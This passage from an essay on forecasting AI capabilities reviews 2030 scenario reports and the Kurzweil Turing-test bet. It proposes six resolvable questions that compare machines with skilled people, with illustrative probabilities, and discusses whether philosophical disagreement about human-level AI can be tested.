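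The agreed rules have already proved useful. In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman claimed that it had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim, though accepting it might have helped him win, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. But passing his test requires a machine to seem human, not to work as well as one. Since a machine might pass and still be unable to learn a job, or might fail because it answered too well, the outcome will be better evidence of how well machines imitate people than of which position is right.

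### Scenarios for 2030

Governments have mostly used scenarios instead of bets. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. It describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and presents all four as plausible without assigning probabilities. By contrast, the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists continued growth in AI's abilities among its key findings.

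The OECD's scenarios don't come with probabilities, so nobody can say that they were right or wrong, but some of the numbers in them can be shown to be wrong. In the stalled scenario, Hobbs and colleagues put the 50% horizon for software at four hours in 2030, about double GPT-5's figure at the time. That is equivalent to about six hours on METR's newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. METR's interval for that estimate was wide, but software progress almost certainly didn't stall soon after 2025.

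The forecasts for using a computer to achieve a specific goal are further apart. By mid-2030, AI would manage tasks of about three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows and more than a month if it continues. This is a good subject for a question because measurement errors are unlikely to hide such large differences. Hobbs and colleagues also allow that public caution, government policy or a lack of investment could cause the stall, so a three-minute result wouldn't by itself show that the technology had reached a limit.

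### Six sharper questions

The following questions compare machines directly with people, so they don't require a true scale of ability. For each question, an independent organisation would run the test using new items that developers haven't seen, and a single system would have to take the whole test. The rules above for pauses and unreleased models would also apply.

**Can machines master a list of their current failures?** Critics who expect a lasting ceiling choose twenty cognitive tasks that skilled people do reliably and the best current system does badly. They can pick the tasks they think are most likely to stay hard for machines, but nobody may change the list later. The answer is yes if, by the end of 2030, one system does at least eighteen of the tasks as well as skilled people. People who expect machines to reach human level soon should expect most of these gaps to close, while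 the critics should expect several to remain.

**Are machines as reliable as people on short tasks?** Professionals and an AI system attempt the same 200 computer tasks, each of which takes a person an hour or two. The answer is yes if, by the end of 2028, the system succeeds at least as often as the professionals. If machines have permanent gaps, the system should keep failing a minority of the tasks. With a success rate near 95%, chance alone typically changes a score by about 1.5 percentage points, so the test could usually distinguish a system at 85% from people at 95%, but not one at 94%.

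**Can a machine learn a job?** To test continual learning, a system starts ten unfamiliar office jobs alongside new employees, with the same instructions and the same number of corrections. The answer is yes if, by the end of 2029, its work in the fourth week is at least as good as the typical newcomer's in eight of the ten jobs. Even in the OECD's scenario of continued rapid progress, machines have weaknesses in continual learning in 2030, so many people on the optimistic side should be cautious too.

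**Can machines do open-ended research?** An AI system and an independent team of researchers answer the same twenty questions from unpublished papers, with equal time and computing power. The papers' authors then decide which results they would accept, without knowing who produced them. The answer is yes if, by the end of 2028, they accept at least as many of the system's results as the team's.

The human team is essential because a raw score can mislead. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test on precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated AI's work as good as a person's or better 47.6% of the time. They describe this as near parity, but the score counts ties in the AI's favour. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, an AI whose work was equally good would score 55%.

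**Can a machine control a robot as well as a person can?** A system and an experienced human operator each control the same robot in homes that neither has seen. The answer is yes if, by the end of 2029, the system completes at least as many of fifty household tasks as the operator does in the same time.

**Does progress slow sharply?** The answer is yes if the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises less than half as much in 2027 and 2028 as it did in 2025 and 2026. The question counts only if somebody trains a model with at least five times as much computing power as any model from 2026, and if the benchmarks still contain enough problems the best models can't solve. If the asymptote view is right, the answer should be yes, though a slowdown wouldn't prove that a ceiling exists.

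The probabilities below are suggestions, not survey results. They are what two people might assign to each question, one who expects human-level machines within about fifteen years and one who thinks the limit of machine learning is well below human level. The last two columns show the probability that an observer who starts at 50% for the first person's view should give it after learning the answer.

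| Question | First person's chance of yes | Second person's chance of yes | Observer after a yes | Observer after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of current failures | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Reliability on short tasks | 75% | 35% | 68% | 28% |
| Learning a job | 45% | 10% | 82% | 38% |
| Open-ended research | 50% | 15% | 77% | 37% |
| Controlling a robot | 45% | 15% | 75% | 39% |
| Sharp slowdown | 15% | 60% | 20% | 68% |

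The answers to these questions may share a cause, so an observer shouldn't update on each one as if it were independent. One advance in continual learning could lead to a yes on several questions, and one obstacle could lead to a no on all of the first five.

Some versions of the two positions lead to such similar forecasts that no outcome would separate them. Someone who expects machines to match people in 2150 would give most of these achievements a low probability and might well expect a slowdown, like a defender of the asymptote view. Someone who puts the ceiling just below human level could expect nearly the same results as an optimist for years.

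The tests would also have to avoid criteria that nobody can observe. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters would have to guess what the company would do.

Borderline results are also hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) addresses this by giving a prediction an easy and a hard version. The hard version of one prediction requires an AI-written game that offers at least ten hours of play and is as good as a game the writer admires. Two AI models judged that AI hadn't met this standard but had probably met the easy one. Using two versions shows how far AI got, but people with no stake in the answer would be better judges than AI models.

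### Is the dispute too philosophical for forecasts to settle?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future rest less on technical facts than on beliefs about history and technological change. In their view, everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or stagnant. They say the answers are "not liable to scientific proof".

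No forecast will prove that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence or that they never will, but people can still test much of the dispute. If human level means doing tasks as well as skilled people, forecasters don't need to decide whether the machine is truly intelligent. If the questions resolve within four years, forecasters don't need a theory of how technology develops over centuries. They also don't need to assume exponential growth, because steady progress could bring machines to human level without it.

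Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think an AI-driven transformation is inevitable from people who think it is likely. Evidence can't move somebody who is completely certain, because if $p$ is 1 in the formula above, it stays at 1 whatever happens. People who think in probabilities can learn from forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These changes show that new information can change such views, though not that the new dates are right.

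An example from Fisher and Severini shows how a forecast can test a claimed ceiling. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his prediction notional, and its failure counts against that ceiling but not against S-curves in general, because adoption can't exceed 100% and so must level off eventually. Modis has also argued for years with Ray Kurzweil about whether technological progress is exponential. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, which forecasts can test.

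Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AGI is inevitable encourages companies and governments to race towards it. If they are right, forecasts can influence whether people halt the work, which is another reason to ask what machines would achieve if it continued.
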